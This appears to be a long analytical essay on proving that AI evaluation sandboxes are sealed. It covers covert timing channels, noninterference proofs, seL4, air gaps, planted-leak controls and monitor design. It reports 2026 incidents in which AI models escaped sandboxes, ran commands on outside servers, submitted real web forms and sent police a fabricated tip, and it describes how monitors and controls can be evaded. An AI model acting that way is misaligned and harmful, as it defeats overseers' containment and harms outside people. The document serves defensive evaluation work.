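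The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is harder to classify. Fortune (2026) reported that the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. A list of whole services could well have included the vulnerable one, wrongly marked as closed, but a list of individual flaws would not have included this one. An evaluator who lists broad items such as "the network" can easily cover everything but can hardly be sure that any item is closed. If she splits them into narrower items, she can check each one but is much more likely to leave some out.

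These cases show that experts can take great care and still miss a route. Like the incidents of 2026, they are a biased sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often lists are incomplete.

The comparison with science also has a weakness, because people designed the sandbox and nobody designed heredity. The evaluator can read the sandbox's code and settings, and she can make it simpler, while a nineteenth-century biologist could do neither with heredity. If she removes the shared disk, every route through that disk disappears, including those that nobody has thought of. An evaluator who doubts that she can think of every route should therefore prefer removing components to adding rules about how an agent may use them.

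A result in computer science also favours simple designs. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies a model in which programs hold rights to objects, such as the right to read a file, and can pass them on. It asks whether a given program could ever acquire a given right. No algorithm can answer this for every system in the model, but one exists for certain restricted kinds of system, so a designer who accepts the restrictions can always get an answer. That answer covers only rights in the model, and not, for example, a signal sent through the speed of the processor.

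Part of Stanford's problem remains even though the evaluator can read the design, because the agent runs on a physical machine with properties that the design does not mention. Gligor concludes that covert channels will appear in any system whose programs share processors, memory or other hardware, whatever its operating system's specification. Marchand and colleagues leave three kinds of escape out of their benchmark: signals through the hardware, breakouts from the virtual machine, and persuading the human operators. The last does not involve the computer, and a technical drawing of a sandbox would probably not include the operators.

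The evaluator is worse off than the scientist in one respect, because an agent, unlike nature, may be searching for whatever she has overlooked. Calling an escape route "unconceived" here means only that the people who made the list did not think of it.

Stanford's problem is therefore most serious for a large sandbox on shared hardware. It is much less serious for a small sandbox on its own machine, where the evaluator can read most of the relevant material. Even then, she has good reasons to believe that her list of escape routes is complete, but no proof.

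### Why the list keeps growing

Every service that the evaluator permits is also an escape route, so she has to ask what else it can carry. In Lampson's example, a service can leak information to its owner through the customer's bill. If the bill can show any of 1,024 amounts, it can carry up to 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the customer insists on four standard prices, it can carry 2 bits, and only a price fixed beforehand carries none. Similarly, an agent that may choose which packages to request from a mirror can convey information by its choice. The evaluator can prevent this by installing a fixed set of packages before the run.

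Services also depend on other services. Under Lampson's rule of transitivity, if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the called program must be confined too. So if the evaluator's list includes a package mirror, it must also include whatever the mirror can contact, and whatever those machines can contact in turn. She can stop only at something she has reason to trust.

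Parts that are harmless separately can form a route together. With n parts there are

n(n − 1)/2

pairs to consider. That is 10 pairs for 5 parts, 190 for 20 and 4,950 for 100. If three parts can combine, a system of 100 parts has another 161,700 groups to check.

Kemmerer gives an example of such a combination. He added to his file system a seemingly harmless operation that lets a program give up its turn on the processor early. One program could then influence when another ran. This alone conveyed no information, because the second program could detect only that it was running. But Kemmerer had also assumed that every program could read a clock. With the clock, the second program could measure how long the first had kept the processor, so the first could encode a message in that time. Kemmerer calculated that the two could exchange more than 6,000 bits per second under ideal conditions.

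Checking every pair takes less work than it might seem, because most parts of a well-designed system share nothing with each other. An analyst with a table of shared resources can quickly dismiss those pairs and trace longer chains without examining every group. But she can dismiss a pair only if she knows everything the two parts share, so if the table omits a resource, she can miss many combinations.

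The list also goes out of date when the system changes. Adding one part to a system of 100 creates 100 new pairs of parts. Gligor shows that changing a system's specification can remove existing covert channels or introduce new ones, and Kemmerer advises analysts to update the table and examine it again whenever the system changes. Repairs also change the system, and they usually fix only the flaws that people have found. At OpenAI, agents regained internet access through a different flaw soon after the July repairs.

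The list can grow even if the sandbox doesn't change, because people learn more about it. Some processors were vulnerable to Spectre before anyone described the attack, so any earlier list that seemed complete was missing it. Known weaknesses also accumulate, and Marchand and colleagues cite a survey that catalogues more than 200 in containers and the software around them. They built their benchmark only from documented types of weakness, partly because unknown ones are "an open-ended, shifting target".

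An incomplete list is still useful. In AISI's first tests with the benchmark, every successful escape used an already published weakness, partly because the testers had put a known weakness into every task. But an evaluator who had closed every item on an up-to-date list would have stopped all of those escapes.

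## What only the design can show

Some leaks would escape an evaluator even if she recorded every event in a run and misread nothing, because no single run contains the evidence. Suppose a computer outside the sandbox sends it a status request every minute, and she has permitted the sandbox to answer "OK". An answer normally takes between 30 and 60 milliseconds (ms). These are the logs of two invented runs:

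| Request sent at | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | OK after 41 ms | OK after 41 ms |
| 10:01 | OK after 38 ms | OK after 38 ms |
| 10:02 | OK after 40 ms | OK after 55 ms |
| 10:03 | OK after 43 ms | OK after 43 ms |

Each log looks normal, since every answer is the permitted one and arrives within the usual time. The logs differ only at 10:02. In run A the agent was idle then, and in run B it was doing a heavy calculation, which slowed the answer by 15 ms. If the agent does this calculation only when the flag begins with a vowel, anyone who knows this can learn something about the flag from the log.

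An alarm that examines one run at a time cannot catch this leak without also going off for harmless sandboxes. Suppose the answer at 10:02 takes 40 ms in one sandbox and 55 ms in another, whatever the agent does, perhaps because the second sandbox's host machine makes a backup at that time. In both, the delay carries no information about the agent. Yet run A could have happened in the first sandbox and run B in the second, with the agent doing exactly what it did in the leaking one. An alarm that stays silent for both harmless sandboxes will therefore stay silent for the leaking one. A transcript might show that the agent meant to send a signal, but not whether its calculation caused the delay.

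### Noninterference

The computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined the property that the leaking sandbox lacks in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. For a sandbox, let i stand for everything the outside sends in, x and y for any two courses of events inside, and O(i, x) for everything the outside observes when it sends i and x happens. Noninterference requires that

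∀i ∀x ∀y O(i, x) = O(i, y)

or, in words, that with the same inputs from outside, the outside observes the same thing whatever happens inside. In the example, the outside sent the same four requests both times and observed different delays, so the sandbox fails.

In Goguen and Meseguer's own version, deleting everything the first group did from any history of the system must leave what the second group sees unchanged. For a sandbox, this means comparing each run with one in which the agent did nothing. If every run looks the same from outside as the idle run, then all runs look the same as each other.

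This definition does not refer to routes, so an analyst can use it without listing every disk, processor or bill that might carry information. But someone still has to decide what O includes. If the log recorded only whole seconds, runs A and B would be identical and the sandbox would pass. Leaving something out of O causes the same problem as leaving a route off a list.

The formula also covers only the outward direction. For the sandbox to be sealed inwards, what the agent observes must not depend on events outside, which is the same condition with the two sides exchanged.

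Taken literally, noninterference would make an evaluation useless, because the harness has to see the agent's commands and somebody has to see the score. Researchers therefore use versions with exceptions. One version, intransitive noninterference, uses a policy that states which parts of a system may directly influence which others. For example, the evaluator's policy might let the sandbox influence the results archive only through the harness. A system can satisfy this policy even if the harness copies everything the agent writes onto a public website, so someone has to examine the harness separately.

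### Properties of sets of runs

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider gave a general account of such requirements in *Hyperproperties* (2010). In their account, an ordinary property, such as "no run contacts an unapproved address", is a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if every possible run is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs, so whether a system has it depends on all its possible runs taken together. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, and so is a limit on the average response time over all runs, because one slow run does not show whether the average exceeds the limit.

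Refuting noninterference therefore takes two runs in which the outside sent the same inputs. The evaluator's 1,000 quiet runs contain 499,500 pairs, but if she gave the agent a different task in each run, she may have no usable pairs.

She could make some on purpose by sending the same requests to an idle sandbox and to a busy one. Answer times also vary by chance, so she would have to compare averages. If σ is the usual spread of the times (their standard deviation) and δ is the delay the agent's work adds, she needs roughly

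n ≈ 16(σ/δ)²

answers from each sandbox to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With a spread of 5 ms and an added delay of 1 ms, that is 400 answers from each. With an added delay of 0.1 ms, it is 40,000. This kind of comparison can reveal leaks that are invisible in any one run. It cannot show that the difference is exactly zero, though, and it tests only the kinds of activity she thought of trying.

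### Checking one step at a time

A proof of noninterference has to cover every pair of possible runs, and there is no limit to how long a run can be. In a second paper, published in 1984, Goguen and Meseguer showed how to replace the comparison of whole runs with conditions on single steps. Two states of the machine are "alike" if the outside cannot tell them apart at that moment. The analyst proves that the outside gets the same answers in alike states, and that every step inside the sandbox leaves the machine in a state alike to the one before. The analyst also proves that when the outside takes the same step in two alike states, the resulting states are alike.

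Noninterference then follows by induction. Two runs start in the same state. At each step, the agent's actions change nothing visible from outside, and any outside action has the same visible effect in both runs. The runs therefore look the same from outside, however long they are.

When the agent writes a file in the sandbox that shares a disk with an outside reporting program, the free space that program can read shrinks. The states before and after the write are therefore not alike, and the proof fails at the "write a file" operation. The analyst has found the leak without running an agent. If she then gives the sandbox a fixed share of the disk and lets the outside program read only the free space in its own share, the condition holds for that operation and she can check the next one.

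A system offers a limited number of operations, so an analyst can check them all. Checking each operation once covers every sequence of them, including sequences that no agent is likely to find. A quiet run covers only the sequence that occurred.

### The seL4 proof

To apply such a proof to a real machine, the evaluator needs two premises:

In the model M, under the assumptions A, what the outside observes does not depend on the inside.

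The real machine behaves as M describes, and the assumptions A are true of it.

therefore, on the real machine, nothing that M counts as an observation depends on the inside.

Mathematics can prove the premise about the model, but the premise about the machine is an ordinary claim about a physical object, and part of that claim is about what an attacker can do.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating-system kernel that leaves as much as possible to other programs. Toby Murray and colleagues published its information-flow proof in *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013). Böhme calls it the first such proof for a fast, industrial-strength microkernel. The proof covers the kernel's C code, not only its design, and a computer checked every step. It establishes a variant of intransitive noninterference, so whoever sets up the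 system must first specify which parts may influence which.

Murray and colleagues worked from a specification, a precise description of what the kernel may do, and relied on an earlier proof that the code does nothing the specification forbids. That proof is enough to show that ordinary properties of the specification also hold for the code, but it is not enough for noninterference. A specification that allows the answer at 10:02 to take "either 40 or 55 ms" would permit both harmless sandboxes, but also the leaking one, which chooses between the two times according to what the agent is doing. The researchers therefore had to remove such choices from the specification before they could carry the result over to the code.

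seL4's information-flow proofs assume that the hardware, the startup code, the compiler that translates the C code into machine instructions, and the small part of the kernel written directly in machine-level instructions are all correct. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), the proofs also require a scheduler that gives each domain, or isolated group of programs, a fixed slice of time in strict rotation. They do not apply to seL4 running with a more flexible scheduler.

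Researchers have since weakened some of these assumptions. They extended the proof that the kernel works correctly from the C code to the machine instructions, which reduces the need to trust the compiler. They also extended the proofs from 32-bit Arm processors to 64-bit RISC-V ones. None of this helps an evaluator who uses ordinary containers, because they share a Linux kernel thousands of times the size of seL4.

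### Time protection

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the seL4 proof has no concept of time, so nobody can draw conclusions about timing from it. The model contains the answer "OK" but not the 40 or 55 ms, so runs A and B are the same there.

Experts knew about the timing gap in seL4's proof before the Spectre attack of 2018, so Böhme's account, in which people learned only from Spectre that the proof had to cover timing, is partly unfair. Murray and colleagues had pointed out that their proof left some covert channels uncovered, and Lampson had described signalling through a computer's speed forty years before them. Spectre showed how much information an attacker could get through the gap. The theorem is still true of the model, but anyone who had read it as "seL4 keeps information confidential", without the exclusions, was wrong.

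In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) argues that operating systems should close this gap by protecting programs from one another in time, as they already do in memory. Her experimental version of seL4 gives each domain its own copy of the kernel. Before switching domains, it clears the traces that recent work left in the processor and pads the switch to a fixed length, so that the time spent clearing reveals nothing. She tested it on Arm and x86 processors, the two most common types.

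*Can We Prove Time Protection?* sets out how one might verify such a mechanism. The kernel can clear or divide up only what the hardware lets it control, so the plan depends on a contract, a list of guarantees that the processor has to meet. By 2023, researchers were trying to connect time protection to the existing information-flow proofs. If they succeed completely, the proof will cover timing, but people who rely on it will have to assume that their processor meets the contract. This is a gain because engineers can check one chip for specific guarantees more easily than they can search for every possible effect of timing.

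### Gaps between the model and the machine

Böhme generalises from cases like this one. He argues that people always reason about a model of a system, so an attacker can break the system while everything proved about the model remains true. He distinguishes several places where the model can differ from the system.

Code can differ from its specification. Cryptographers regard SHA-3, a standard method of computing digital fingerprints of data, as highly secure, but a programming error in its most widely used implementation let attackers get around it. Murray and colleagues avoided this problem by proving their result about the code itself.

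The compiled program can also differ from the source code in ways that matter for secrecy. A programmer may have a program overwrite a password in memory after using it, but the compiler can remove that step because no later instruction reads that memory. The program still computes the same results, so a proof that the compiler preserves results remains valid, but the password stays in memory.

The compiled program runs on a processor, which can also have faults. Böhme describes Zenbleed, a fault in one generation of AMD processors that let a program inside a sandbox or container read data belonging to other programs on the same machine. Even a perfect proof about the sandbox software might not have covered this fault. The second premise was false, and the software's developers could not have seen that from their own code.

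Stated assumptions can also be attacked. Böhme cites a group that examined two small security architectures with published proofs, identified nine assumptions behind the proofs, and built an attack on every one. The assumptions were mundane, for instance that all components use keys of the same size.

It can also be hard to tell what a theorem covers. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, reportedly needed a week to understand seL4's correctness proof well enough to prepare two lectures on it. An evaluator who cites a proof in a methods paragraph will rarely have studied it for that long.

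Böhme concludes from these cases that people must assume exploitable flaws exist in any sufficiently large software system. This is a sensible working rule, but the cases don't establish it as a fact, because he chose ones where the assurances had failed. He also regards formally verified systems such as seL4 as among the most secure ever built, because writing the proof exposes many errors and the finished proof excludes large classes of flaw.

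### Prove, attack, repair

Herley and van Oorschot hold that nobody can prove rigorously that a real system is invulnerable to all attacks, and Böhme agrees. He proposes a procedure called meta verification, which narrows the gap between the formal model and the real system in repeated rounds. It begins with the software S, the assumptions A, the properties P that S should have, and the formal framework F, meaning the logic and the tools that check the proof. The team proves that S has P under A, and then attacks the real system.

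If an attack succeeds despite the proof, something in A, P or F was wrong or missing. The team first corrects that, so that the unchanged software fails its proof. It then repairs the software, proves the result again and launches the next attack. Correcting the proof first also reveals other holes of the same kind, which the team could miss if it repaired only the software.

The work on seL4 after Spectre roughly follows this pattern. The attack exposed a property missing from P, time protection is a repair, and the hardware contract adds to A.

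Böhme models the idea on the work of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who described mathematics as advancing through proofs and refutations. The idea also answers an old objection to computer-checked proofs by giving attackers the role that readers have in mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because many of them read the proof and use it, and in 1979 three computer scientists predicted that program verification would fail because hardly anyone would read proofs about programs for pleasure.

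Böhme goes too far when he claims that his procedure resolves the split between formal proof and real systems, which Herley and van Oorschot consider insurmountable. His loop ends when an attack finds no counterexample, so its last result is another silence, with the usual limits on what silence can show. Böhme writes that even a formal security proof "must end with the invitation to find new vulnerabilities". This silence is still stronger evidence than the silence of ordinary runs, because the attackers had a written list of assumptions to target.

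### What the impossibility results rule out

Some people object that containment is impossible to prove even in principle, and they can point to theorems. In one of the oldest, from 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that no algorithm can tell, for every system in their model, whether a given right can leak. The model is a table with a row for each program and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the program has over the object. Commands change the table, for example by letting a file's owner give another program the right to read it, or by creating new programs and files. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it into a cell that did not contain it.

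The proof builds a table whose commands imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Cells along the diagonal stand for the machine's memory, and the right leaks exactly when the machine halts. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts, so none can decide for every table whether a right leaks. A program that tries all sequences of commands in order of length will eventually find a leak if one is possible, but if none is, it may search forever without being able to report this.

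But the theorem denies the existence of one method that works for all systems. It does not deny that a particular system has a proof. In symbols, with A for an algorithm and S for a system, it states

¬∃A ∀S (A gives the right answer for S)

which is compatible with a simple proof about one S. If a system has no command that adds a right to any cell, no right can ever leak, and the proof is that sentence. In the same way, nobody can write a program that decides for every program whether it halts, but anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and stops will halt.

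The result also depends on tables being able to grow without limit. If no command can create new programs or objects, only finitely many tables are possible, and an algorithm can in principle go through them all. In practice there may be too many, since ten programs, ten files and three possible rights in each cell allow 2^300 tables, or about 2 × 10^90. Even a small table may therefore be hard to check, and the designer has to choose commands simple enough for a short argument to cover all the tables at once.

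The theorem implies that, in any given reliable proof system, some safe systems have no proof of their safety. If every safe system had one, an algorithm could search for a leak and a proof at the same time and would always find one or the other. The theorem rules out such an algorithm. An evaluator who fails to prove her sandbox safe therefore can't conclude that it leaks. She can simplify the design until she finds a proof, without having to determine whether the designs she rejected were safe.

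Automatic checkers involve a similar compromise. Böhme describes analyses that err on the side of reporting flaws that don't exist. If such a tool is designed to catch every flaw of a certain kind, works correctly, and reports none, the program has no flaws of that kind. But the tool may also raise false alarms, sometimes so many that a developer overlooks the real flaw among them.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues make a more recent argument, directly about AI, in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). They consider an AI that is far more capable than people and can run any program, and a containment program that predicts whether the AI's behaviour will harm humans and stops it if so. A program that first runs some Turing machine and then harms humans will do harm if and only if the Turing machine halts. A containment program that always predicted correctly would therefore solve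 the halting problem, which is impossible.

The argument is valid, but it concerns containment that depends on predicting what the program inside will do. A sealed sandbox does not depend on such predictions. Noninterference must hold for all x, where x is anything that happens inside, and the analyst proves it by checking how the boundary responds to each operation. If no operation has an effect outside, then the program's last step, "harm humans", has none either, whether or not the Turing machine halts.

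Alfonseca and colleagues' argument is stronger when something has to leave the sandbox. If the agent sends out a program or a plan and people then use it, no automatic judge can correctly classify every possible output as harmful or harmless. The evaluator can avoid needing such a judge by letting less out. A harness that returns only "pass" or "fail" releases one bit per run, and she can decide in advance what she will do in either case. But she would also lose the transcript, which is often the part of the evaluation she learns most from.

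### Pulling out the cable

Physical disconnection isolates a computer from networks without anyone having to understand its software. A computer with no network cable and no radio equipment cannot exchange network messages with anything, whatever its settings or software flaws. Security engineers call this an air gap. It protects against a misconfigured proxy, an undiscovered weakness in a package mirror and a colleague's careless update.

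An inspector can also check it directly by following every cable from the machine to its other end. This takes care, because wireless equipment is often built into the main circuit board, and many servers contain a second small computer for remote administration, with its own network socket. But one machine has few enough parts that she can check them all, and she doesn't have to understand millions of lines of code.

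For an AI agent, though, the air gap has to enclose more than the sandbox. In Hawk and Inspect the model runs outside the sandbox, so disconnecting the sandbox alone would end the run. The evaluator would have to move the harness and the computers that run the model inside the gap too. For a large model, that may mean a room full of equipment, with many more cables to trace and software that she could previously treat as outside the boundary.

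People still have to carry the task and the software across the gap and bring the results out, on a drive, on paper or in their heads. Malicious programs have reached disconnected industrial plants on removable drives. The machine's operators can also talk to the agent, which might persuade one of them to do something for it. In the laboratory, researchers have made disconnected computers signal through sound, heat, light and stray radio waves, though only to a nearby receiver.

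The evaluator therefore has to assume that the inspector found every connection, that no component contains a hidden radio, that nobody reconnects the machine after the inspection, that the people and drives crossing the air gap carry only what they should, and that no receiver is listening nearby. Some of these assumptions may be false, but a guard, a locked door and a second inspection give her evidence about most of them. She has no comparable way to check that a Linux kernel contains no unknown flaw.

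On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Previously, the restriction had covered only cybersecurity tests and some other high-risk ones. The company dropped some public evaluations and took others offline. It plans to keep the wider restriction until it confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch the behaviour that prompted the change.

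Claude models had submitted real forms on live websites and run commands on a university's server through a flaw in one of its scripts, among other things. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than those it had disclosed in July and September. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a homicide on 18 July. The police system marked it as spam, and Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later.

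Most of these cases seem to have involved websites that the models could reach because their tasks required the web. If so, the connection was a permitted route, and the tip could have gone out from a sandbox that was sealed in every sense defined here. The same is true of an incident AISI reported in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic notes that the model was deliberately given internet access for that test. Preventing either incident would have required permitting fewer routes, since a proof that no unpermitted route existed would not have stopped them.

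An evaluation can be offline because the computer has no connection or because a software rule blocks the one it has. An inspector can see only a missing connection by looking at the computer. None of the press accounts describes anyone physically disconnecting a machine. In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary uses narrower wording than the other reports and writes that Anthropic restricted "some types of internet access" during testing.

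Anthropic's condition for restoring access is a negative claim, that its monitoring will not miss this kind of behaviour. When it tested its new detection and blocking measures on the cases it had reported, they blocked every one. But people had already found those cases, and Anthropic expects to disclose others as it searches more transcripts.

Taking an evaluation offline also changes what it can measure. Developers compare models' web search skills with public tests that run on the live internet by default, according to Search Engine Journal. An evaluator can use a stored copy of the web, where no form reaches a real police department, but she then learns how the model behaves on the copy rather than on the live web. Anthropic announced no change to web access in the products it sells. Where it has dropped a test of web use without replacing it, it has protected strangers from the test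 but knows less about what the model will do when customers send it to the same websites.

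## How planted leaks and deliberate attempts make silence informative

When a hospital laboratory tests patients' samples for a virus, the technicians also test a positive control, a sample they know contains the virus. If the control comes out negative, something is wrong with the chemicals or the machine, and they discard every negative result from that batch. A negative result is evidence only if the test would have come out positive had the virus been present.

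Careful technicians use a weak control, because a test that detects a lot of virus may still miss a small amount. They may also add harmless genetic material to each patient's sample and check that the test finds it, since a substance in one sample can block the reaction even when the separate control works.

The evaluator's 1,000 quiet runs are negative results without a control. To add one, she has to ask whether each of the four steps from an open route to its discovery would have happened. Deliberate attempts make the first two steps more likely. A tester who sets out to escape makes it much more likely that something tries an open route, and a skilled tester makes it more likely that the attempt works. Planted leaks, which are harmless crossings that the evaluator makes on purpose, test the other two steps. They let her measure how often her instruments record a crossing and how often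 a person recognises it.

### Fifty planted leaks

Suppose the evaluator sets up her own server outside the sandbox and opens a temporary route to it alone. Over several weeks, a script inside the sandbox sends 50 harmless messages along this route during otherwise ordinary runs. The reviewers know that she may plant leaks, but not when. If they knew the dates, they would read more carefully on those days, and she would not be measuring their usual work.

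A monitor that flagged every run would catch all 50 leaks and be useless. Over-flagging is a danger in tests of hacking skill, where legitimate actions look like attacks. She therefore counts a leak as noticed only if a reviewer identifies it as a crossing, and she counts the false alarms in runs without a planted leak.

If the reviewers notice 48 of the 50, the estimated rate is 96%. The true rate, r, could be lower if she was lucky. To find a one-sided 95% lower bound, she looks for the rate at which she would have only a 5% chance of doing this well or better:

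r⁵⁰ + 50r⁴⁹(1 − r) + 1,225r⁴⁸(1 − r)² = 0.05

The three terms are the chances of noticing all 50, exactly 49 and exactly 48. The solution is about 0.88, so she can report a rate of at least 88%. Even noticing all 50 would have given a bound of only 94%.

The detection rate for one route can be much lower than the overall rate. Suppose 40 of the leaks went straight to her server, 10 went through the package mirror, and both misses were among those 10. The estimate for leaks through the mirror would then be 80%, with a lower bound of about 49%. Agents at OpenAI got out through a similar approved service, so she should send more planted leaks through the mirror before she relies on the 96%.

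In her earlier calculation, the evaluator guessed that an instrument records half of all crossings and that a person recognises half of those. She can now replace 0.5 × 0.5 with the measured 0.96:

d = 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.0096

This is nearly four times the old detection probability. She can apply it to her existing 1,000 runs only if the same instruments and the same kind of review covered them. If she has improved the monitoring since, she has to recheck the stored records with the new version.

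Suppose that she has also added a different kind of monitor and now believes that the undetectable share is 10% instead of 30%. The probability of silence despite an open route becomes

s = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9904^1000 ≈ 0.1001

With the same 20% prior, the probability of an open route after 1,000 quiet runs is about 2.4%. The table shows the effect of each of her two changes separately.

| Figures used | Detection probability | Undetectable share | Probability of an open route |
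|---|---|---|---|
| Original guesses | 0.0025 | 30% | 8.2% |
| Measured noticing rate only | 0.0096 | 30% | 7.0% |
| Smaller undetectable share only | 0.0025 | 10% | 4.2% |
| Both | 0.0096 | 10% | 2.4% |

Nearly all of the remaining 2.4% comes from the undetectable share. If she used the cautious 88% instead of 96%, the result would still round to 2.4%.

### The share that planted leaks cannot measure

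Most of the improvement from 8.2% to 2.4% depends on the evaluator's figure of 10% for the undetectable share, which she judged rather than measured. Planted leaks cannot measure that share, because somebody has to think of a route before planting a leak in it. For example, ten thousand messages planted through the mirror would give no information about signals sent through the speed of the processor. She should therefore publish the 10% as a judgement.

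Deliberate attempts can inform that judgement, because testers sometimes find routes that the evaluator had not thought of. Suppose they find ten such routes, and her monitoring flagged their activity on nine. This suggests that it misses about 10% of unfamiliar routes, but with only ten cases, the upper 95% bound is 39%. If the undetectable share were that high, the probability of an open route would be about 9%, which is higher than the 8.2% she had before this work. Her monitors may also do worse on routes that testers cannot find.

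### Monitors that miss different things

The evaluator could have reached 48 out of 50 with two mediocre monitors. If each misses 10 of the 50 planted leaks and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

of the leaks, or 2 out of 50. If they share a blind spot, they may miss the same 10, and the second monitor adds nothing. By comparing the two lists of misses, she can see which is closer to the truth, at least for the kinds of leak she planted.

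Monitors that work on different principles are less likely to miss the same attacks. A monitor of network traffic does not depend on what the model writes, so the model cannot mislead it by describing a real attack as part of a game. Anthropic's monitor caught far more of Mythos 5's attack when the model's reasoning was left out of the transcript, so even checking one transcript both with and without the reasoning can help.

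OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two kinds of monitor. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. Although the two kinds work on different principles, they run in sequence, so cases that the detectors miss never reach an investigator. If two monitors each catch 80% of crossings and their misses are unrelated, they catch 96% between them when they run side by side, but only 64% in sequence.

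OpenAI has a good reason for the sequence, because it saves computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, and running the most compute-intensive investigators on everything would use far more. Separate network controls partly compensate for what the sequence misses. According to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI is adding several independent controls that detect attempts to get around its network restrictions, and it watches approved connections for intrusions and unusual volumes of data.

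The same report lists "deception-based tripwires", which are decoys. One example would be a false password stored where no task should lead. A decoy helps most with recognition, because a reviewer who sees someone use that password does not have to work out whether the action was part of the exercise.

Detecting a leak is of little use if the run continues. On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It reached the outside through a misconfigured network service and put questions to a public chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, the monitoring system detected this in under 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. But the run did not stop automatically, as OpenAI had intended it to, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later.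 The incident was in effect an accidental positive control, which the monitoring passed and the automatic stop failed. An evaluator who plants a leak should therefore let the response to the alarm finish and check that the run ends.

### What a failed connection establishes

The simplest test from inside is a program in the sandbox that tries to contact an outside address. If it gets an answer that the evaluator did not permit, she knows before the first run that the sandbox is not sealed. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the machines had internet access that nobody knew about. One ordinary request from inside would probably have revealed it beforehand.

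A failed connection shows only that one method failed on one route at one moment. The outside address may have been out of service, or a filter may have blocked that address while letting others through. The test program may also have been broken. As a positive control, the evaluator should run the same program on a machine with internet access and confirm that it gets a response. She should also run it inside the sandbox with the permissions and tools that the agent will have, since a connection that fails for a restricted test account may work for the agent.

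*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes how a model's success on a test of dangerous abilities sets only a lower bound on what the model can do. Sandbox tests have a similar limit. If a tester gets out, we know that at least that much can cross the boundary, but a failed attempt doesn't show that nothing can.

But a serious failed attempt is far better evidence than a quiet run. Suppose a tester always tries an open route if there is one, and an attempt still works with probability 0.2. A successful message arrives at the evaluator's own server, so nobody has to spot it in a log. The detection probability is then 0.2, and an open route would survive 11 attempts with probability

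0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.086

Under her original guesses, a detectable route would have gone undetected through 1,000 ordinary runs with probability 0.082. Eleven failed attempts therefore give about as much evidence as the thousand runs, provided that the attempts are independent. A tester who repeats one method eleven times learns little more than from trying it once. For instance, the three failed attempts on OpenAI's repaired software service did not rule out a different flaw.

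Testers also need enough time and computing power, since an attempt may fail only because it was stopped early. AISI and Irregular found that measuring what recent models can do in cyber tasks requires letting them process large amounts of text.

Some precautions make ordinary silence less informative. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic's new rules require outside evaluators to confirm whether their tasks are impossible. This is sensible, because agents are more likely to look for a way out when they are stuck. But if fewer agents test the boundary, each quiet run is weaker evidence that it would hold, so deliberate attempts to get out have to provide the missing evidence.

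Anthropic has also built a classifier that looks in real time for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This protects people outside the test, but after a block nobody knows whether the sandbox alone would have stopped the action. To find out, an evaluator has to repeat the attempt with the classifier switched off, in a copy of the sandbox where an escape would do no harm.

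### Tying each run to a configuration

A check tests only the configuration it was run on. If a colleague changes the package mirror after run 600, a test from before run 1 does not directly cover the last 400 runs. The evaluator can still rely on the test for those runs if she learns of the change, knows exactly what it was, and can argue that it created no leak.

She can find out by storing a checksum with every run. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and with a good method any change to the contents almost certainly changes the code. Hers should cover the network settings, the container image, the permitted routes and the version of the monitoring software. For the container image, the program has to read the image itself, not its label. She can then sort her 1,000 runs by configuration and match each group to the checks she made on it.

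Her planted leaks also changed the configuration by opening a temporary route to her server, which the finished sandbox is not supposed to have. Those runs need their own checksum, and afterwards she has to confirm that she closed the route, or she may leave a real leak in the sandbox.

The longer she waits between checks, the more runs take place after an unnoticed change. If she makes 20 runs a day and checks once a week, a route that opens at a random moment stays open for an average of three and a half days, or 70 runs, before the next check. With a quick connection test before every run, a route that the test can find would rarely stay open for more than one run. She can't repeat weeks of deliberate attempts that often, so it makes sense to run the quick test every time and repeat the deliberate attempts after each change and at regular intervals.

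A check can also go out of date while the checksum stays the same. Somebody may publish a flaw in the container software, a real company may register the fictional company's domain, or a more capable model may replace the old one. The checksum covers only the evaluator's files and doesn't reflect these changes, so she should also give each check an expiry date.

### New checks after the summer of 2026

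At the end of August, Anthropic began requiring outside evaluators to validate internet paths. Infobae's *Anthropic retoma las pruebas de Claude con nuevas medidas de seguridad* (2026) reports that evaluators must run their tests without internet access, allow only the connection to the model, and review the configuration before each evaluation. There is an exception for tests that need the internet.

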